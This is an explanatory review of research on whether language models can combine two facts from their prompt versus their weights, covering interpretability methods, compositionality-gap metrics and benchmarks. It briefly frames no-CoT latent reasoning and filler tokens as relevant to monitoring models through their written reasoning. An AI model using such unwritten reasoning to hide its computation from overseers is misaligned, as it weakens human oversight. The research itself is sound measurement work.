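# Combining Two Facts from the Prompt or from the Weights: What the Comparison Shows About Language Models

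## What it means for a language model to combine two facts

A two-hop question is a question whose answer depends on two facts taken in sequence. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", one must first identify the performer as John Lennon and then identify his spouse as Yoko Ono. A prompt can state both facts before asking the question, or it can contain only the question, so that the model has to supply both facts from what it learned in training. Models that must answer immediately do far better when the prompt states the facts. In *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), three large open models scored 100% on chains of two real-world facts when the prompt stated them, and 37 to 64% from memory.

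Researchers call each of the two facts a hop. The middle item, which the question never names (here John Lennon), is the bridge entity. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) used that term in *HotpotQA* for Thom Yorke in the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" An in-context fact is written in the prompt. A parametric fact is held only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model may have acquired it through pretraining on vast amounts of text, later fine-tuning on a smaller set, or a direct edit to the weights. Many facts are in both places. A model that reads in its prompt who performed "Imagine" probably knew it already, so Detkov and colleagues replaced every name in their in-context test with an invented one.

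In latent composition, a model combines the facts internally and answers without writing out any intermediate step. A model using chain of thought (CoT) instead writes its reasoning before it answers, such as "The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono." Experiments on latent composition forbid CoT, a condition known as "no-CoT".

Combining facts matters to people who update models, because they need a model to draw the consequences of a new fact. A model may learn who has just become president and still fail to name the president's spouse, even though it knows whom that person married. Combining facts also matters to people who supervise models by reading what they write, because they need to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down.

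### What happens inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that processes text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word or part of one. One Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which run once each in a fixed order. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores. To produce another token, it adds that one to the text and runs the whole stack again.

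Chain of thought makes a difference here. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the bridge entity is part of the text, and the next run can use it from the first layer. Without chain of thought, the model must get from "Imagine" to "Yoko" in a single pass through the layers.

The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state it receives instead of replacing it. Without the symbols, the equation that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give for this is:

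new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running total at one position. Only later layers can read what a layer adds to it, since earlier layers have already run.

Attention, the first of the two added terms, moves information between positions. Each position copies most from the positions that match it best, so attention works as a lookup over the prompt. In GPT-style models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. If the prompt contains both facts, attention can find the sentence about "Imagine" and the sentence about Lennon's spouse.

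The second term comes from the feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and has no direct access to the others. Facts are usually stored there. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes an MLP as a large number of pairs, each with a key that responds to some pattern in the input and a value that favors the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports a similar division, in which attention passes information about the sequence to the MLPs and the MLPs hold the memories. But according to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), it is mainly attention that extracts the requested attribute at the end of a prompt, and attention's own weights often store the links from subject to attribute.

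### Reading hidden states and swapping them

The logit lens applies the unembedding step, which normally follows the last layer, to the hidden state at a middle layer and lists the words that score highest. Lincroft and colleagues show it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the token "Tower".

The logit lens is simple and needs no extra training, but it can miss a lot. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed to give plausible predictions for several model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, its top guess was often just the input token. One reason is that a middle layer may represent the same thing differently from the last layer, and the unembedding fits only the last. (Their tuned lens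 addresses this by learning a small translation step for each layer.) A word that the logit lens fails to show may therefore be present in another form. This matters for two-hop questions, because the lens hardly ever shows the bridge entity. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested this on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could answer. The lens put the object of the fact among its top ten words in 78% of cases at the point that states it, but in at most 0.1% at the bridge position across layers 8 to 26.

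Activation patching tests whether a model uses what a hidden state contains. In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a similar prompt and overwrites one hidden state with a saved one. If the answer changes, the saved state contained information that affects the answer. Lincroft and colleagues copied the "Tower" state from layer 20 into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though "Paris" had ranked only third under the lens.

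Such an experiment measures different things depending on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model handles language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. Patching a state from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the state is enough to restore the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary for the answer. Even if a patch has no effect, the patched component may still matter, because some networks have backup components that take over when the usual one breaks.

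The best-known evidence that MLPs store facts comes from Meng and colleagues, who ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Adding random noise to the subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also changed individual facts by editing a single MLP, which is also consistent with MLPs storing facts.

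### Why the second lookup has to wait

The example question has the form spouse(performer(Imagine)), so the performer has to be found before the spouse. If both facts are in the weights, the MLP that links Lennon to Ono responds to Lennon, the bridge entity. His name isn't in the prompt, so an earlier layer has to add it to the residual stream before the second lookup can start. The layers run only once, so if the name is added late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. If both facts are in the prompt, the logical order is the same, but the name is already in the text, where attention can find it from any layer.

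Researchers had already traced a pathway that does the two lookups one after the other in small transformers trained on synthetic data. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same order in six models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They searched for the bridge entity at the last token of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" and for the final answer at the end of the full prompt. They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a relative of activation patching that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9, on questions the model answered correctly. The logit lens would have missed the bridge entity in the early layers, because its name was not yet among the top words.

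The order is clear enough, but the method found the bridge entity in only 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the model answered correctly. Biran and colleagues also report that the bridge entity generally appears later when a model knows both facts but still gets the question wrong. Their averages show this in four of the six models, while in the other two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier.

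### The first experiments

Early work on chaining facts put all of the facts in the text. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty toy tasks, one of which needs exactly two facts. For example, the system reads that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football, and must say where the football is. HotpotQA did something similar with 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and in one of its two settings the system received the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones.

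Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a transformer, to judge statements true or false from up to 16 facts and 9 rules in the prompt (*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*). It scored 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained on reasoning chains of at most three steps still got 97.6% right on five-step chains. A transformer of that generation could chain premises given in the prompt, after enough training on the task.

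In the same year, *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) tested a model on questions such as whether a whale has a belly button. The prompt contained the rule that mammals have belly buttons, among distractors, but the harder version left out the fact that whales are mammals. Accuracy was 99.7% with both facts in the prompt and 88.8% when the model had to recall one. (With no facts in the prompt it was 65.2%, so the model could answer some of the questions without any inference.) The paper also tested the model on the missing facts separately. The model scored 99.7% on questions where it got the missing fact right, and adding the facts it got wrong to the prompt raised the overall score to 98.3%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from recall, and the model could combine a remembered fact with a written one as well as it combined two written ones.

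In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, from scratch on artificial facts, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. The training set contained the premises and 90% of the conclusions that follow from them. The test asked for the remaining 10%, with no premises in the prompt. They contrasted this with earlier work that supplied the premises at test time, and remarked that people do not need every relevant fact repeated to them. BERT did well on some rules that need one premise, reaching 98.28% precision on equivalent relations. On the two-hop rule, it reached 99.98% on the facts it had trained on and 0.01% on new facts.

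The failure was nearly total, but poor recall is not the only possible cause. The test gave the combined relation its own name, as if asking for someone's "grandmother" without mentioning a parent's mother, whereas "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" spells out both steps. BERT therefore had to work out from examples which two relations the new one stood for, as well as remember the two facts.

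Kassner and colleagues got much better results, up to 76% precision, when they sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations. They took this as a sign that models can learn two-hop rules in a rich enough setting. But the groups also allow a shortcut, because a model that sees the same conclusion for nine members of a group in training can apply it to the tenth without using a bridge entity.

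## How the prompt-versus-weights comparison works

Each of the two facts in a two-hop question can be in the prompt or in the weights, which makes four combinations, or cells. In the two mixed cells, one fact is in the prompt and the model has to recall the other.

Mixed cells are awkward to build from real facts, because a model that already knows both can ignore the prompt. Inventing half of the chain solves this. The prompt "Dora Velt's favorite singer is John Lennon. Who is the spouse of Dora Velt's favorite singer?" supplies the first fact and leaves the second in the weights. "John Lennon's locker number is 418. What is the locker number of the performer of Imagine?" does the opposite. No training text contains either answer, so the model has to use the prompt and its memory together. (The locker prompt also needs a few other people's locker numbers, or the model can just repeat the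 only number in it.)

Talmor and colleagues' question about whales and belly buttons mixed the two sources, since the model had to recall that whales are mammals but could read the rule about mammals in the prompt. Other designs look mixed but aren't. In one condition, Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under their real names, but the weights also held every one of them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) paired an invented first fact with a real second one, but taught the invented one by fine-tuning, so the weights held both.

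The comparison also works for other kinds of inference, and *Latent learning* (2025) applies it to reversed facts. A model can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle", but the paper argues that it generally can't when that sentence was only in its training data.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model does well when both facts are in the prompt and badly when both are in its weights. It may be failing to recall one of the facts (the recall explanation). It may recall both and lack the skill of combining them (the skill explanation). Or both lookups may work separately, but the result of the first arrives in a form, or at a layer, that the second can't use (the handoff explanation). Each predicts a different pattern of accuracy over the four cells:

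| Where the facts are | Recall explanation | Skill explanation | Handoff explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the prompt | High | Low | High |
| First in the prompt, second in the weights | Falls with every second fact the model can't recall | Low | High |
| First in the weights, second in the prompt | Falls with every first fact the model can't recall | Low | In between |
| Both in the weights | Lowest, since either fact can be missing | Low | Low |

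Under the recall explanation, accuracy depends only on which facts the model has to recall from its weights. Suppose it recalls 85% of first facts and 80% of second facts, and the two are independent. It should then be right 85% of the time when it has to recall only the first fact, 80% when it has to recall only the second, and 68% when it has to recall both. If the experimenter drops every chain that contains a fact the model doesn't know, the predicted accuracy rises to about 100% in every condition.

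The simple form of the skill explanation is the easiest to refute, because a model that can't combine facts at all should also fail when both are in the prompt. But a model could combine facts in the prompt and still lack a separate skill for combining stored facts, and its success with the prompt wouldn't rule that out.

The handoff explanation predicts that the mixed cells will differ from each other. When the prompt names Lennon, the model can start looking up his spouse from the written name in the earliest layers. If it has to recall Lennon instead, it must match that result to the sentence about him in the prompt. Attention can do this in any remaining layer, so recalling Lennon late does less harm than it would if the second fact were stored in an MLP halfway up the network. The match could still fail if the result is in the wrong form.

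The layer-order version of this explanation implies a rough success rate. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact in a chain would be in an earlier layer than the second in half of cases. If order were the only obstacle, a model should therefore correctly answer about 50% of the chains whose facts it knows, and more if it stores some facts in several places.

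A missing skill can't always be clearly distinguished from a failed handoff. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer whose lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly. For facts the model had seen only on their own, the upper layers still failed to use that entity to look anything up, because training on single facts had mostly taught them to turn a finished result into an output word. This could be called a missing skill in the upper layers or a failed handoff between the lower and upper layers.

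### The compositionality gap and the composition rate

Both of the usual measures start by asking the model each single fact separately. Let K be the number of chains for which it answers both single questions correctly, and C the number of those K chains for which it also answers the two-hop question correctly. Then:

composition rate = C / K

compositionality gap = (K − C) / K = 1 − composition rate

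Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. They found that GPT-3 models often failed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts even after answering both parts correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found a gap in newer models too. It was 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 39% for the 405-billion one, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) measures the composition rate, defined almost as in the formula above, and reports that it was very low in most of its settings. The model could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but failed when asked for the birthday of that person's friend.

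Papers use the same name for different formulas, so their numbers often can't be compared directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick's written definition divides the failures by all examples, while the figures of 72% and 39% divide them by only the examples whose single steps the model got right. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark that joins a commonsense step to an arithmetic one, subtracts accuracies instead. On average, models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases and the joint question in 51%, which the paper reports as a 29% gap. Counting only the cases where models solved both steps separately, the gap would be about 36% or more. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) compares accuracy on two-part math problems with the product of the accuracies on the two parts, which assumes that a model's errors on them are independent.

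### An invented example

In a made-up example, an experimenter has 100 two-hop chains, and the model answers both single-hop questions correctly for 72 of them. Of those 72, it answers the two-hop question correctly for 25 from memory with no written reasoning, and for 70 when the prompt states both facts.

composition rate from memory = 25 / 72 = 35%

composition rate from the prompt = 70 / 72 = 97%

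The compositionality gap from memory is 47 / 72, or 65%. Dividing by all 100 chains would give 47%. The two conditions differ by about 62 points, or 45 chains. With only 72 chains, the 35% accuracy from memory has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, far too small to explain the difference.

Ignorance doesn't explain the gap either, since the model knew both facts in all 72 chains. If the comparison had used all 100 chains, ignorance could have explained part of the gap, because the prompt would have supplied facts the model lacked in the other 28. If the questions were worded the same way in both conditions, the gap also doesn't come from misunderstood questions or badly formatted answers. If layer order were the only cause, we would expect about 36 correct answers from memory, but the model gave 25.

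But when both facts are in the prompt, the model no longer has to recall them in the middle of a longer question, it does a different kind of lookup, and the bridge entity is written out for it. The 62-point difference includes all three effects, so it doesn't measure how much skill at combining facts the model lacks.

Mixed cells, where the prompt states only one of the two facts, would narrow this down. Suppose the model answers 65 of the 72 when the prompt states only the first fact, and 40 when it states only the second. Stating the first fact then recovers 40 of the 45 lost chains, and stating the second recovers 15. The handoff explanation predicts this result, but so does the possibility that the model recalls the first fact when asked for it directly and fails to when a longer question contains it. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening inside the network. For example,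 in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on chains by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 by copying a model's own hidden state into a different layer, which adds no new information.

### Why success in the prompt proves less than it seems to

There are good reasons to doubt that combining facts is the same operation in both conditions. If it isn't, we can't conclude from the 97% that the model can combine facts and only has trouble recalling them.

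One reason is that attention finds facts in the prompt, whereas recalling stored facts depends heavily on MLPs. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on chains in the prompt until its accuracy was nearly perfect. Skipping all of its MLPs at test time made almost no difference. Large models are more complicated, but the result shows that a network can learn the prompt task without using the components that hold most stored facts. Such a network could follow links in a text perfectly and still be unable to recall a stored fact about someone it has just identified.

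The bridge entity itself is also different. In the prompt, "John Lennon" appears at the end of one sentence and at the start of the next, and each occurrence is a string of tokens that passes through every layer. The model never has to turn the result of one lookup into the starting point of another. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this conversion is exactly what fails with stored facts. Training on "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" teaches the model to produce the name as an output, and training on "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" teaches it to use the name as an input. A hidden state suited to producing the name may not be suited to looking something up with it. (They offer this as a hypothesis, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports something close to it by replacing the hidden state at the bridge.)

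When both facts are in the prompt, a model might combine them before it reaches the question. If the sentence about "Imagine" comes first, attention can link it to the sentence about Lennon's spouse while the model processes that second sentence. The hidden state at "Yoko Ono" could then already contain a connection to the song, so the model would need only one step to answer the question. This can't happen when the prompt contains only the question.

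So the 97% shows that the model can interpret nested questions and follow a link that is written down. It may not do as well when the link exists only as a hidden state.

Models also fail with both facts in the prompt, but one result of this kind is only weak evidence for the skill explanation. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts for 165 questions about invented families, places and numbers. They report that in the 36 cases where the model answered every sub-question correctly, it got the main question wrong 88.9% of the time. They conclude that the bottleneck is combining facts, not looking them up. But the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and 36 cases, and their figures for the separate task families add up to 28 failures, or 78%. The model also missed at least one sub-question in more than three quarters of the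 original cases, even though the facts were in the prompt, so it struggled with lookup as well.

### Checking that the model knows each fact

Experimenters usually ask a model for each fact once, so that they don't mistake ignorance of a fact for failure to combine the two. Yu and colleagues consider this check too lenient, because a model can answer correctly once without having reliable access to the fact. They required a correct answer to each sub-question and consistent answers across several paraphrases of each fact. On 390 questions about dates and the order of events, the consistency requirement removed 15 to 44% of the cases that had passed the simpler check. The measured rate of failure to combine dropped by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so most of the failure remained.

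A check can also be too strict. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that a model stores but can't recall when asked a bare question. In its example, a model can complete the Wikipedia sentence about the first gig of the band Oasis when given the words leading up to it, but can't answer a question about where Oasis played their first show. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates storage from retrieval by experiment. In Pythia-410M, a small model, the experimenters restored failed retrieval by copying in a hidden state that had formed while the model was processing a request for a fact. The model gave the exact answer 96% of the time when the state came from a request for the same fact and 95% when it came from a request for a different one, so the state was not supplying the fact itself.

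In two-hop tests, a model can pass the check for a fact in one wording but fail to recall it in the wording of the two-hop question. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by phrasing each sub-question to match how the fact appears in the chain. Even so, the check shows only that the model can recall the fact when asked directly.

### Invented names, distractors and guessing

With invented names, a model can't answer from memory in the prompt condition. But the two conditions then use different items, with unfamiliar names in the prompt condition and well-known people in the weights condition, so some of the difference in results may come from the names.

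Distractor chains keep the model from answering correctly just by naming the only candidate. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with artificial names, saying, for example, that a species belongs to a certain genus and the genus to a certain family, and then asked for the species' family. With one chain in the prompt, the model answered correctly. Adding one unrelated chain of the same kind cut the probability of the right answer by about half and made the model almost as likely to name the other family. The model had been picking out a family without working out which one was right, but without distractors it would have appeared to be doing two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues put ten distractor chains in their prompts, in random order, and Detkov and colleagues used sixteen.

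The number of chains also determines the score a model would get by guessing. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives the birth years of three people, links each of three more people to someone in the first group who shares their birth year, and asks when one of the second group was born. Guessing scores 33.3%, and the paper uses three people because guessing would score 50% with two. With eleven chains, guessing would score 9%. No model in the paper reliably beat 33.3%, even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Each experiment therefore has to test whether its own model can combine facts given in the prompt.

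The memory condition has no list of candidates, so the score expected from guessing depends on the question. If the 72 invented chains had all asked for one of four equally common answers, guessing would have produced about 18 correct answers, and the 25 would be much less impressive. Balesni and colleagues therefore shuffle the right answers among the test questions and measure how well the model predicts the shuffled ones. A model that does no better on the real answers has learned nothing about which answer goes with which question.

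### Shortcuts, wording and grading

Shortcuts inflate the score when the facts come from the weights. If the two facts, or the first item and the answer, often appear together in training text, the model can learn to associate them without using the bridge entity. To reduce this, Detkov and colleagues dropped chains with a direct Wikidata link between items that aren't neighbors in the chain. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* instead asks about combinations nobody would have written down, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

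The wording of a two-hop question can change a model's accuracy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 20 chains whose single facts it knew perfectly. It answered 12 correctly with one phrasing of the two-hop question and 14 with another. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Two chains out of 20 could be chance, but *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found a difference of similar size on 213 questions. Qwen2.5-7B, using only facts from its pretraining, got 51% when completing a sentence and 40% when answering a question. Testing facts from the weights with sentence completion and facts from the prompt with questions would therefore introduce a difference of around ten points that comes from the wording alone. The birth-year models in *Physics of Language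 Models* did no better with other wordings, so rewording doesn't always help.

Automatic grading adds errors. A program that checks for "Yoko Ono" may reject "Ono" or "Yoko Ono Lennon". The best figures on such errors come from mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22 to 29% of each model's apparent failures to combine steps to faulty grading or formatting. Excluding those cases lowered the share of problems counted as such failures from 33–48% to 24–37%. Math answers are harder to grade than names, so the error in two-hop questions is probably smaller. Grading would still make the model look worse at combining facts if an experimenter accepted several forms of the answer to a single-fact question but only one for the two-hop question.

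### Keeping the model from writing its reasoning

If a model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the test has in effect changed from one with both facts in the weights to one with the first fact in the prompt. A small slip in enforcing the rule against writing intermediate steps can therefore erase the difference that the experiment is meant to measure. Yu and colleagues found that chain of thought recovered 70 to 75% of the cases in which a model knew the facts but failed to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared OpenAI's o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, with GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning phase. The gap was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, although the two models differ in other ways.

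The simplest way to prevent written reasoning is to tell the model not to do it. Balesni and colleagues told their models to answer directly, with no text before or after the answer. Newer tests also restrict the output itself. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. It uses prompts written for each benchmark and constrains the output format to keep the model from producing reasoning tokens before its answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to rely on the model following an instruction.

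## Tests on facts that pretrained models already know

The easiest way to test composition from memory is to ask about real-world facts. A large language model has already learned who directed *Jaws* and when that director was born, so an experimenter can ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws* without first training the model on either fact. But outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, and some of it may state the combined fact directly.

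### Chains of one to six real facts

Detkov and colleagues published their benchmark, ImplicitHop, in October 2026. They took popular entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 30 relations that each have a single value, such as director, father and birth year. They followed relations at random from one entity to the next to produce chains of one to six hops, and kept 200 of each length. They discarded any chain in which an earlier name revealed a later one, as "University of Oslo" reveals Oslo.

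Detkov and colleagues tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on these chains under three conditions, with reasoning mode off. In the first, the prompt stated the chain's facts with invented names, among 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. In the second, the prompt contained only the question, and a chain counted toward a model's score only if the model could answer a question about each of its facts separately. In the third, the prompt stated the facts with their real names, among 16 real decoy chains, so the model could use both the prompt and its memory.

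The scores of 100% from the prompt and 37 to 64% from memory were for two hops. On longer chains, the memory scores were at most 12% from four hops on, and 2 to 6% at six. Prompt scores stayed at 94% or higher up to three hops, but then they fell too. Kimi scored 99% at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek was down to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. (A model that picked one of the 17 chains at random and gave its last item would score about 6%.)

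Kimi's losses also grow as the chains get longer. Its score at four hops is 82% of its score at three, its score at five is 72% of that at four, and its score at six is half of that at five. These ratios would be about equal if every extra hop carried the same risk of a mistake. The memory scores show the same pattern. A model has to join facts once at two hops and three times at four hops. If each join were equally hard, a model that gets 64% at two hops would get about 26% at four, but no model got more than 12%. One would expect this if the whole chain has to fit into a fixed number of layers, although longer chains may also just contain more awkward questions.

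### Real names and invented names

The invented names are unlikely to explain why models do better when the facts are in the prompt. Unfamiliar names and 16 irrelevant chains should, if anything, make the task harder.

The third condition allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same real names as the memory condition and only adds the written facts. At six hops, models scored 36 to 71% with the written facts and 2 to 6% from memory alone. Models therefore still did better with facts in the prompt when the names stayed the same.

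The reason real names help so much is less clear. With invented names, the same models scored 4 to 29% at six hops. The weakest of the three models in the third condition scored 36%, more than the best prompt-only score (29%) and the best memory-only score (6%) combined. So the models weren't simply answering some chains from the prompt and others from memory. They may have changed source from one hop to the next, recalling a fact when attention failed to find the sentence that stated it. Or familiar names may just be easier to match from one sentence to another, in which case the models' knowledge of the facts contributed little. Testing models on made-up facts about real people, such as locker numbers, would distinguish these explanations, but ImplicitHop doesn't include such a test.

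### The same models on a random graph

The models did badly on ImplicitHop's second test, even though the prompt contained everything they needed. The prompt lists 50 to 60 nodes with random two-letter labels, followed by the links between them, written like "AB-CD". Each node has three links on average. The question is about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbor of the starting node 99 to 100% of the time, but a node two hops away only 9 to 40% of the time and one three hops away 12 to 24% of the time. Twelve other open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern. Other versions of the question were no easier. Models were right 93 to 100% of the time about whether a given node was exactly one hop away, but were close to chance at three hops, and none could list all the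 nodes two hops away more than 12% of the time.

The three-hop scores are no better than guessing, and neither are the weaker models' two-hop scores. Judging by the size and density of the graphs, about 8 of the 55 nodes should be exactly two hops from the start and about 14 exactly three hops, so a node named at random would be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three.

Both tests put the facts in the prompt, but they require different kinds of lookup. A Wikidata question names the relations to follow. "The director of Jaws" has one possible value, and the sentence about the director's birth year repeats the director's name, so the model has one correct place to attend to at each step. A graph question gives only a starting node and a number of steps. The starting node has three links on average, and each neighbor has links of its own, one of which always leads back to the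 start. The model therefore has to track several candidates and then exclude any that are also direct neighbors of the starting node, since those are one hop away. The node labels don't help, because they are meaningless and can appear on either side of a link.

So the 100% at two hops shows that models can follow a marked path, but not that they can search for one. Smaller models can fail to follow even a marked path, as the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* showed.

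### Chains of unrelated facts

Around the start of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. He built questions out of facts that have no reason to appear together. The first fact in each question gives a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. That number identifies something else, such as the Xth state to join the United States or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + X. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus rubidium's atomic number. A three-hop question adds another step, such as asking for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

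Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. He also checked that the questions were fair. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing.

Without written reasoning, the scores were much lower, and they depended on whether the prompt contained filler:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
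|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% at two hops and 3.9% at three. Every model was at or near chance at four hops. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, though one commenter suggested that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model.

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt added after the question. It contains no information, but the model has to process 300 more tokens before it answers. These tokens add positions but no layers, and they probably help because each position gives the network another chance to carry out a lookup, although Greenblatt didn't look inside the models. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he found that filler raised Opus 4.5 from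 45% to 51% on competition math, whereas earlier research had found that models released before 2024 couldn't use it.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each answer, showed the model 20 worked examples, limited its output to 20 tokens and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that unseen reasoning still inflated the results significantly. The model's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since reasoning would have helped there too.

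### The same questions with the facts written out

Greenblatt then put the facts in Opus 4.5's prompt, with a table for each hop that listed every possible entry, such as the physics laureate for each year. When he repeated the tables and the question in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it had done worse than Opus 4, which got 31% even with filler. Both versions use real names, so the gap between prompt and memory doesn't depend on ImplicitHop's invented names.

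However, the tables make the prompt version very easy. Greenblatt points out that a model can solve it by matching strings, without any knowledge. Like the Wikidata chains, the tables leave only one place to look at each step.

He also tried a different way of combining facts from memory, which is more informative about why chains are hard. He asked for the sum of two numbers that the model had to recall, such as an atomic number plus someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right when he repeated the question five times. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two such numbers, and Opus 4.5 got 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. (The second set leaves out atomic numbers as ingredients of the sum, so the two sets aren't quite the same.)

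Opus 4.5 could therefore recall two facts within one longer question and combine them without writing anything, but it failed when it had to use the result to look up another fact. Poor recall or a general inability to combine facts would not easily explain this failure. The handoff explanation fits much better, because the sum exists only as a hidden state, and the model has only the remaining layers to get from that state to an element's name.

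Some models combine well-known facts more easily than obscure ones. When two-hop questions were limited to states and elements, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to the model being unusually good at remembering who won which award.

### Countries, years and shortcuts

By 2024, the kind of fact had already been found to make a large difference to how well models combined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models on 7,232 two-hop questions, filtered to remove shortcuts. They kept a question only if its first item and its answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also asked each question with the first item removed. If a model still answered correctly,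 they assumed it could have guessed and left that question out of its score.

The best models could rarely answer the remaining questions without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o correctly answered 7.6% of the questions whose two facts it knew, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4%. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% correctly.

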